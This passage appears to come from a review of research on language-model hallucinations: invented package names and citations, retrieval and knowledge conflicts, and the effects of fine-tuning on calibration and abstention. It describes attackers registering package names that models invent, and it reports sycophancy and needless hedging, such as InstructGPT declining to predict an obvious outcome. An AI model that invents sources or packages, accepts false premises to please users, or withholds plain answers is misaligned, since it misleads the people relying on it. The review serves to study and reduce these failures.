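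Invented software packages carry a different risk. Packages are bundles of code that programmers download by name from public registries and build on. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. About 20% of the packages that the code called for didn't exist. The average was at least 5% for commercial models and about 22% for open ones. Models often repeated the same invented name when asked again, so an attacker could register a malicious package under that name and wait for someone to install it. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, had already uploaded an empty package under a name that models kept inventing, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Queen and Zou found that invented package names are now less common but still occur.

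### Fewer inventions per answer, many in circulation

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews on 42 topics and tried to find every work it cited. The cited work didn't exist for 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these models rarely invent references. Some other models still invent them. Turner (2026), in a commentary called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate of invented references for the leading models as at or approaching zero.

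Invented references in published papers, by contrast, have become more common. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from four collections of scientific papers. Some real references can't be matched to any database because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the excess over the share of unmatched titles before ChatGPT. Their data ended in August 2025. They calculate that if the trend continued to December, papers from that year contain about 147,000 invented references. In August the rate was 0.39% on the preprint site arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law.

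A separate audit in *The Lancet* covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The *Lancet* team found 4,046 fabricated references in all, while Zhao and colleagues estimate about 8,100 for a single month in the same archive, PubMed Central. Much of this difference is probably due to method, since the *Lancet* team identified individual fakes and Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess. Both teams found a steep rise, although the *Lancet* team says paper mills and changes in indexing may have contributed to it, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

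Delay explains part of this. The *Lancet* team puts the time from submission to publication at 100 to 200 days, so a paper published in January 2026 was probably written with a model from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Courts also take time to rule on the filings they criticise. If models invented less in 2026, the fall would appear in journals only later, and the decline in court cases may be an early sign of it.

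*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked almost 70,000 citations from ten commercial models and found that improvement depended on the provider, so newer models weren't always more reliable. None of the models gave formal citations unless the prompt asked for them. When three or more models gave the same citation, it was real 95.6% of the time. That fits the evidence on rare facts, because several models are likely to recall a much-cited paper but unlikely to invent the same fake one.

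Published error rates also tend to describe old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the typical model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared online. A reader who judges current chatbots by such studies will usually expect too many invented references.

The number of fake references can grow even as models invent them less often, if more people use the models. If a million people each ask for ten references and a model invents one in 10,000, it still produces 1,000 fakes, and the people who receive them have less reason to be suspicious than users of GPT-3.5 had. Zhao and colleagues found that most papers with fake references contain only a few among many real ones, as one would expect if authors accept a mostly good list without checking all of it.

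Journals and preprint sites catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The fakes are hard to spot by eye because they are on topic, correctly formatted and often credited to real researchers. Searching for their titles would expose most of them.

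## Answers that contradict supplied documents, 2020–2026

Models that answer from memory do worst on facts that few pages mention, so developers began giving them pages to read. In 2020 Lewis, Perez and colleagues at Facebook AI named this approach retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. Chatbots now do this whenever they search the web.

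Retrieval works very well on short factual questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with web search answered 95.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and about 3% of that set's official answers are probably wrong. But retrieval also gives the model a source again, and the model can depart from it, as the translation and summarising networks did.

### From a question to a cited answer

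Suppose the pump manufacturer builds a support chatbot on its manuals and warranties. A program cuts the documents into passages of a few hundred words. A small network called an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When a customer asks how long a pump's warranty lasts, the system converts the question the same way and picks the few passages whose lists are closest to the question's. It pastes them into the prompt with an instruction to answer from them and cite them, and the language model writes its reply.

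Each step can go wrong. The search may return the warranty for an older pump, which has nearly the same wording. If the model then faithfully reports that warranty's 12-month cover period, the customer gets a false answer, but the model has made no contextual error. Fan and colleagues class this as a retrieval error, not a hallucination. The search may also find the right warranty but return a passage that ends before the cover period is given.

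A model may ignore the right passage in its prompt and answer from memory. It may also merge two passages. If one gives an 18-month warranty for a pump and another gives 36 months for its motor, the model may give 36 months for the pump. Or it may give the correct period but cite a clause about shipping damage, which doesn't support the answer.

Xu and colleagues also count omitting something important as a contextual error, but only for tasks that call for a complete account of the source. They list it alongside contradictions and unsupported additions, known in summarisation research as intrinsic and extrinsic errors. For example, a summary of the warranty might not mention that the cover lapses after a home repair.

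### Changing a fact in the document

Researchers alter a document to test whether a model's answer comes from the document or from memory. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another of the same type. In one edited passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

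They summarised the results in a memorisation ratio:

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions the model answers with the original answer, and pₛ is the share it answers with the substitute. The ratio excludes answers that match neither, and a model that always followed the passage would score 0. Models trained on ordinary search questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on news questions gave it up to 75% of the time. The ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion weights.

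Training probably accounts for some of the models' tendency to answer from memory and contradict a supplied document. Their training passages came from a search program, and when a passage lacked the answer, a model could lower its loss only by recalling the answer from memory. Longpre and colleagues found that retrieval quality during training affected how much a model relied on memory. Adding edited passages to the training data almost eliminated the problem.

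A careful human reader might also doubt a passage about a war on Taiwan. Graders found that 84% of the edited passages read naturally, compared with 98% of the originals, so some of the models' failures to follow the passages may have been a reasonable response to garbled text. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by having a language model write fluent passages supporting the false answer, and the models they tested then gave that answer about 96% of the time. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces familiar names in documents only with names that can play the same role, which avoids nonsensical text such as a newspaper awarding degrees.

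Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran the experiment on more recent models. The test put one confident false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about facts such as who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The problem had largely shifted from models ignoring the supplied text to models repeating its errors.

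### What makes memory win

Models relied more on memory in a second version of the test, in which they first answered from memory and then saw the false sentence, presented as a conflicting new source. Claude now followed the sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Models were less likely to follow it when the subject was well known. Jeripity Venkata estimates that the odds of a model following the false sentence fell by 31% to 40% for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in the subject's Wikipedia page views. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 84.6% of the obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the famous ones.

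Researchers disagree about whether a subject's popularity best predicts when a model will contradict a supplied document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that this matters more than popularity. This is surprising, because conflicting training text ought to leave a weaker memory. Jeripity Venkata tested a related measure, how often people had edited the subject's Wikidata entry, and found that it predicted nothing once popularity was taken into account. Both results may be right, because a film's director doesn't change however often people edit the film's entry, so edit counts are a poor measure of whether facts are stable.

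How often models follow a false sentence in a document depends heavily on the wording of the request. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, they followed it almost every time. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge, they still followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They confirmed that larger models tend to rely more on memory, and that most models do so more for countries that people write about often. But frequency made no difference in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, perhaps because it had seen even the rarer capitals often enough to remember them. Averaged over six kinds of fact, post-training lowered the share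 of remembered answers by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 20.9 points in the chat versions of Ministral-3. Rephrasing the question changed the share by at least 80 points in one model.

Given these results, it makes little sense to call a model stubborn or gullible from one prompt. The measure can also mislead. Fouilhé and colleagues found that several small models couldn't name the author of any book in the test when the prompt contained no false statement. These models gave no remembered answers because they had none, which looks the same as careful reading. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises the same objection to the memorisation ratio.

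### When the document is wrong

A model that always follows the document would score perfectly in Longpre's experiment, but would also repeat any errors in the document. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, therefore tested both whether models ignore a document and whether they repeat its errors. They wrote 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, and altered the answer in each supporting document by varying amounts.

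In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document. Given a document that stated 30 mg, it answered 30 mg. When Wu and colleagues changed the document to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. Across all the examples, models were less likely to adopt a document's figure the further it was from the answer they gave without it, and also when they had assigned that answer a high probability.

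When GPT-4o's memory was right and the document was wrong, it followed the document 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus, the best of the six models, did so 31.3% of the time. Both models made the reverse error, keeping a wrong answer from memory when the document was right, only about 4% of the time. GPT-4o readily adopts small errors from documents, the kind a reader is least likely to notice.

However, a model can be right to follow a document that contains an error if the user only wants to know what the document says, as with the misprinted warranty. Someone who asks how much of a drug is safe wants the correct figure, and a prompt doesn't always make clear whether the user wants the document's answer or the correct one.

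### Components that carry supplied and remembered facts

Each attention step in a Transformer has many heads that work in parallel. A head assigns weights to earlier positions in the text and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, who first ran the capital-city experiment in 2023, found that some heads made the remembered capital more probable and others made the capital in the prompt more probable. By scaling the output of a single head, they got a model to give the capital in the prompt 88% of the time.

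Jin and colleagues (2024) found a similar division between memory heads and context heads, though a head that mainly does one job may still do some of the other. Li and colleagues (2025) found that heads can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly, and that the effects of altering several heads don't simply add up, as Fouilhé and colleagues report. A developer therefore can't expect to make a model faithful by switching off a fixed list of memory heads.

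Sun and colleagues (2025) traced contextual errors to two faults that can occur together. Some attention heads that should carry information from the document into the answer fail to retain it, and some feed-forward layers add so much information learned in training that it displaces what the document supplied. According to Jeripity Venkata, experiments that intervened on these components support both causes.

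Fouilhé and colleagues converted the internal state after each layer into token probabilities, to see which answer the model would have given had it stopped there. In every family of models tested, the probabilities of the answer remembered from training and the answer in the supplied document separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

### Long inputs and missing answers

A model may also miss a fact because of where the fact appears in the prompt. In *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 questions with 20 passages, only one of which contained the answer. The model got about 76% right when that passage came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was tenth. It got 56% with no passages, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth. Developers have since trained models on much longer inputs, and the leading ones now have little trouble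 finding a single sentence planted in a long text.

Text placed between a false statement and the question can still change how often a model follows the statement. Fouilhé and colleagues put about 128 tokens of prose on plant cells between a statement naming the wrong capital and the question. This raised the rate at which one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, from a family released in 2023, followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. The same kind of filler made some newer models follow the statement less often, by almost 39 percentage points in one Ministral-3 model. Nobody has a good explanation for this. A coherent passage that elaborated on the false statement made all 31 models more likely to accept it.

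Supplying more passages doesn't reliably help either. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each question, both models they tested this way became less accurate overall. The models gave the altered fact less often and more often gave answers that matched neither their memory nor the altered document. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that 2% to 15% of answers still came from memory when every passage contained the substituted answer.

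A model should abstain when the supplied passages don't contain the answer, but having passages can make it less likely to abstain. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren and colleagues found that Google's small open model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without documents, and to 66.1% with documents that were on the subject but didn't contain enough information to answer. The documents supplied plausible names and dates, and the model used them. Irrelevant passages can also cause errors. Jeripity Venkata cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which models that could answer a question correctly failed to do so more than 60% of the time when unrelated text preceded it.

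### What web search removes

*HalluHard* measures how well search solves the problem when questions are hard and answers are long. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions on court cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model, playing the user, asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The model being tested had to cite a source for every factual claim, except in programming, where citations are rare.

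An automatic judge then looked up each cited source, read the full text where it could, including PDFs, and checked whether the source existed and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For code, the judge instead checked whether each response used packages or functions that don't exist. The table gives the percentage of claims that were hallucinated or, for code, the percentage of responses with hallucinations. GPT-5.2 ran in its reasoning mode.

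| Subject | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search eliminated most invented sources. On the research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Search was less effective at preventing citations of real sources that don't support the claim. Those failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. A citation to a real paper is therefore weak evidence that the cited claim is true.

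Fan and colleagues say this is partly because the models often couldn't open the PDFs that their searches found. A model that has read only a paper's title and abstract can still write a detailed sentence about its results, using details that weren't in what it read. The researchers also noticed that GPT-5.2 tended to cite research papers, while Claude tended to cite encyclopedias, which are easier to read online and probably easier to report correctly.

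Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply also reappeared in later ones, and error rates rose with each turn except in programming, where the follow-up questions tended to get narrower. In a separate set of short questions, models abstained more readily about works that Fan and colleagues had made up than about real but obscure ones, possibly because a few traces of a work in the training data are enough to prompt a guess.

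These rates are much higher than most users would see, because the researchers chose subjects on which models were likely to fail. The judge was also imperfect. It agreed with two human annotators' joint verdict on content for 87.9% of about 120 claims, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. Newer models have since replaced both models, and GPT-5.2 made clearly fewer errors than GPT-5, so current rates are probably lower.

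### Airlines, lawyers and clinics

The best-known case of a chatbot contradicting its own source began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline never explained how its chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model, but retrieval systems make the same kind of error.

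Legal research tools search databases of real cases, which should prevent the invented citations that have embarrassed lawyers who used ChatGPT. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested the leading tools in 2024 and reported in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) that Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support its claim. A real case that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than an invented one, because a lawyer has to read the judgment to discover the mistake.

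Medical summaries do better, at least when the source is a single conversation. Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from consultation notes written by a language model. Hallucinations appeared in 1.47% of the sentences, and the notes left out 3.45% of the information that the clinicians looked for. The clinicians rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination if errors were independent.

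### News assistants

News is a hard test because the facts are often too recent to be in a model's training data and the sources disagree. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the EBU and BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rate 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problems were sources that were missing, wrong or didn't support the claim (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with at most 24% for each of the others.

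In one answer, Gemini used a satirical Radio France programme as evidence on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, added words to a quotation from it and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper. The 45% figure covers more than hallucination, since it includes answers that lacked context or presented opinions as fact. The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which most users wouldn't do. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round, published in February 2025, to 37%.

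Later tests had mixed results. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting for *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). The best chatbots got over 90% right when choosing from a list of answers, but their accuracy fell by 11% to 13% when they had to answer in their own words. In May, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error in tests by Forum AI.

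An assistant can also report its source correctly when the source is propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that NPR and the company NewsGuard built from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. A month later, Reporters Without Borders found chatbots serving content from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, according to *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (Euronews, 2026). Better grounding wouldn't have prevented this, because the fault lay in the choice of documents.

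### Rates for summaries of supplied text

Published hallucination rates for grounded summaries range from under 1% to over 20%, mostly because they count different things. Vectara, which sells retrieval systems, runs the *Hallucination Leaderboard*. Models summarise short documents, and a trained classifier counts the summaries that contain anything the document doesn't support. In August 2025 the best models had rates between 0.6% and about 1%. Short documents contain little for a model to confuse, and the classifier misses some errors.

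*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes Vectara's attempt to fix the second problem. Its new judge, FaithJudge, is a language model given examples of hallucinations marked by people, and it covers answering questions and describing tables as well as summarising. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates measured with FaithJudge for selected models, from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4o at 15.85%. Vectara has also started a leaderboard with a larger and more difficult set of documents, and its scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

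All the models in these two lists date from 2025 or earlier. A buyer comparing current products would do better to run a few hundred of their own documents through each one and have someone check the results. They would first need to decide whether to count faulty sentences or faulty summaries, since the same model will look worse when summaries are counted.

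## What fine-tuning did to models' readiness to answer, 2022–2025

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a text predictor with no post-training. When customers asked it to summarise a text or answer questions from one, it made up information 41% of the time. InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version, did so 21% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the fine-tuning method, which OpenAI also used for ChatGPT. The method reduced contextual errors, but about a year later one of its developers argued that part of it teaches models to make factual errors.

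### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example responses to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, and to rank the model's responses to 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which response a contractor would prefer. They used the reward model's scores as the reward for reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

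Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Answering from memory on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although its smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they weren't certain, InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at doing so instead of stating a falsehood.

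### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on InstructGPT, explained in a 2023 talk, summarised by The Decoder, how fine-tuning on correct answers can teach a model to guess. If an example question asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the example answer is "Sci-Fi", the pretrained model already has this fact in its weights, so it learns to give an answer that it can recall. Another example might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". If the film wasn't in the pretraining text, the model can't recall its name, but it can still learn to answer this kind of question with a name, even when it doesn't know the right one.

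Fine-tuning can also do the reverse and teach a model to withhold facts it has. A contractor who doesn't know when the pump manufacturer started business might write "I don't know" as the example answer when the model could have recalled 1968. Contractors can't reliably avoid either mistake, because they don't know which facts are in the weights. Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model to imitate ChatGPT, because the small model holds fewer facts.

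Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already made a similar argument about imitation in general. A person who knows more than the model has less need to ask questions, so a model that imitates this person will ask equally few and guess at what it doesn't know.

As a remedy, Schulman proposed including some example answers that express doubt, then using reinforcement learning, in which bad guesses can lower the model's reward, to teach it when to express doubt. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, spelled out this reasoning and limited it to questions answered from memory. Goldberg thought imitating example answers worked well for tasks based on a supplied text.

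A reader commenting on Goldberg's essay objected by citing the InstructGPT experiments, in which models trained only on example answers invented less than GPT-3, and less than the models that also had reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning appeared only in the largest model. But the experiments counted additions to a supplied text, where Goldberg's version of the argument predicts no harm. Other readers raised a better objection, asking why, if fine-tuning changes all the weights, the model wouldn't simply learn that the film is called *Solo*.

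### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model. To find out which facts the model held, they first put each question to it in ten different prompts, each with four other questions and answers as examples. For each prompt they collected one answer by greedy decoding and 16 by sampling, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups.

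| Group | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not used | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not used | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

For example, when asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes correctly answered Punta Gorda and sometimes answered Belmopan, so the fact counted as "maybe known".

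Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and correct answers. The sets were the same size but had different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model did learn the unknown facts, but much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the examples, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and its test accuracy was lower. With a training set that was half unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. A simple formula fitted the results well:

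accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

K is the share of the whole training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the set consists of unknown examples, learning all of those examples should produce a drop of about 4.2 percentage points, close to the measured drop.

Training on unknown facts alone did far more damage. Accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Either stopping early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm. Training on maybe-known facts gave higher test accuracy than training on highly known ones (43.6% against 40.5%), perhaps because it gave the model practice in recalling facts that it only sometimes got right.

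### Guessing or forgetting

The lower accuracy could mean that the model had learned to guess, as Schulman argued, or that learning new facts had damaged its knowledge of old ones. Gekhman and colleagues favoured the first explanation, because accuracy also fell on types of question that weren't in the training set. Learning where unfamiliar places are, for instance, could cause errors about who founded a company.

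Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later repeated the experiment on Qwen and Llama models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, and their results point to the second explanation. Accuracy on facts the models knew before fine-tuning rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed stable.

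Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others with codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Learning a million facts about realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning facts about codes never lowered it by more than 4. If the harm came from unfamiliar facts teaching the model to guess, both kinds should have had similar effects. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference between similar names. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents real cities, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan.

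This is good evidence that the models were forgetting, but it doesn't refute Schulman, because the test used only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, and he was mainly worried about questions that it couldn't. Gekhman and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar questions in their training examples. *PRISM* (2026) describes another problem, which Ghosal and colleagues identified in 2024. Fine-tuning on obscure facts can make a model pay less attention to the subject of a question, so it gives a generic answer even when the right one is in its weights.

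Whichever explanation is right, the practical advice is much the same, which is to match example answers to what the model learned in pretraining. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote example answers to include only claims that the pretrained model could recall consistently. This reduced factual errors in two small open models, improved their refusals and largely preserved their other abilities. Meta had already tried this kind of matching in its Llama 3 models, according to Gekhman and colleagues.

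Fine-tuning on ordinary example answers probably does much less harm than fine-tuning on many facts the model doesn't know. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on factual questions fell only from 82.0% to 79.5%. Accuracy rose to 86.0% when they changed only the attention layers, which prevents the model from learning many new facts, and to 85.2% when they penalised the model for moving away from its own earlier predictions, which still lets it learn new facts.

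### Fewer errors and worse calibration

Reinforcement learning left GPT-4 less well calibrated than it had been after pretraining, although it was supposed to teach models when to express doubt. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) treats this as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations. The model had probably not lost much knowledge, since OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pretrained and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. OpenAI also measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, so the calibration result is weak evidence about free-text answers.

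Post-training can reduce errors and damage calibration at the same time. Suppose a calibrated model answers many questions with two possible answers each, and always gives the more likely answer a probability of 70%. That answer is right on 70% of the questions. If the model's answers are sampled from these probabilities, it will be wrong 42% of the time, because it will pick the less likely answer 30% of the time. Now suppose preference training raises the probability of the more likely answer to nearly 100%. The model will be wrong only about 30% of the time, but its probabilities will imply an error rate near zero.

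Later measurements mostly agree that preference training harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one Mistral model: one only pretrained, one also fine-tuned on example answers, and one that had preference training as well. The last was the worst calibrated. Its preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO also had the worst calibration of the methods compared in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025).

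Fine-tuning doesn't always harm calibration, though. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than the pretrained ones at every size tested. Developers can also repair some of the damage afterwards. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), adjusting GPT-4o's confidence with the help of a small pretrained model reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 21 percentage points to 7.

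OpenAI credits post-training with making GPT-4 more factual. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding contextual errors and 19 points higher at avoiding factual ones. Some of that gain must come from better pretraining. Comparing GPT-3 with InstructGPT better isolates the effect of post-training, because both started from the same kind of pretrained model.

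### Why eat socks after meditating?

Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that there were many theories, and that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It added that no hard scientific evidence supported the theories, but it never questioned whether anyone should eat socks. GPT-3 also accepted the premise, so fine-tuning didn't create the problem.

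Preference training can make it worse. A reward model learns from the answers people choose, and people may choose a fluent, agreeable explanation over one that says their question is mistaken. Reinforcement learning then makes such explanations more common. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to favour the user's view over the truth. Schulman said in the talk that this kind of training relies on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". A ranking also shows only which answer raters preferred, not whether the other one contained a serious falsehood.

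Ouyang and colleagues' simpler explanation for the socks was that few of their training prompts contained a false premise. They did see the raters' influence in the opposite fault, needless hedging. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. The contractors had instructions to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model had probably learned to favour hedging even when the answer was obvious. Ouyang and colleagues thought that more training examples of both kinds could greatly reduce these faults.

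### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Fine-tuning examples can teach a model to abstain on facts it lacks, if the developer can find out which ones those are. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a pretrained model answer every training question once. They kept the correct answer in each example, but added "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples with the usual loss.

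Models trained with R-Tuning declined between 87% and 99% of questions that nobody can answer because they are based on a false premise or an invented concept. Models fine-tuned in the ordinary way declined between 1% and 35%, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse. The tests used three models with 3 to 13 billion weights.

The same test gives only mixed support to the idea that ordinary fine-tuning makes models more likely to answer. The smallest and largest fine-tuned models refused less often than their pretrained versions, but the middle-sized one refused more often.

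R-Tuning's gains on ordinary questions were uneven. Zhang and colleagues scored how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. On one set of exam questions, the largest model scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. But on unfamiliar topics in another test, the mid-sized model scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than without it (78.1).

Unanswerable questions also can't show how many right answers a model loses by abstaining. Gekhman and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they took their half-unknown training set and replaced the answers to all the unknown questions with "I don't know". The model trained on it answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all the test questions, wrong answers fell from 57.0% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43.0% to about 36%. The model therefore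 lost roughly one right answer for every five wrong ones it avoided. That would be worthwhile for questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer can be dangerous, but not for a pub quiz, where a wrong guess is usually no worse than no answer.

The labels also suit only the model that produced them. Goldberg warned that a model trained to copy another model's refusals may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered. Even for a single model, the right labels change when it gets a search tool. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore adapts this kind of training to models with retrieval and uses a refusal as the example answer only when the model and its documents together can't supply the fact.

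## Instructions missed, dropped or replaced, 2022–2026

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 to do what its users asked, and companies soon sold similar models as assistants. Unlike earlier translation and summarising systems, an assistant gets its task from the prompt, along with any rules for doing it, so it can get every fact right and still not do what the user wanted.

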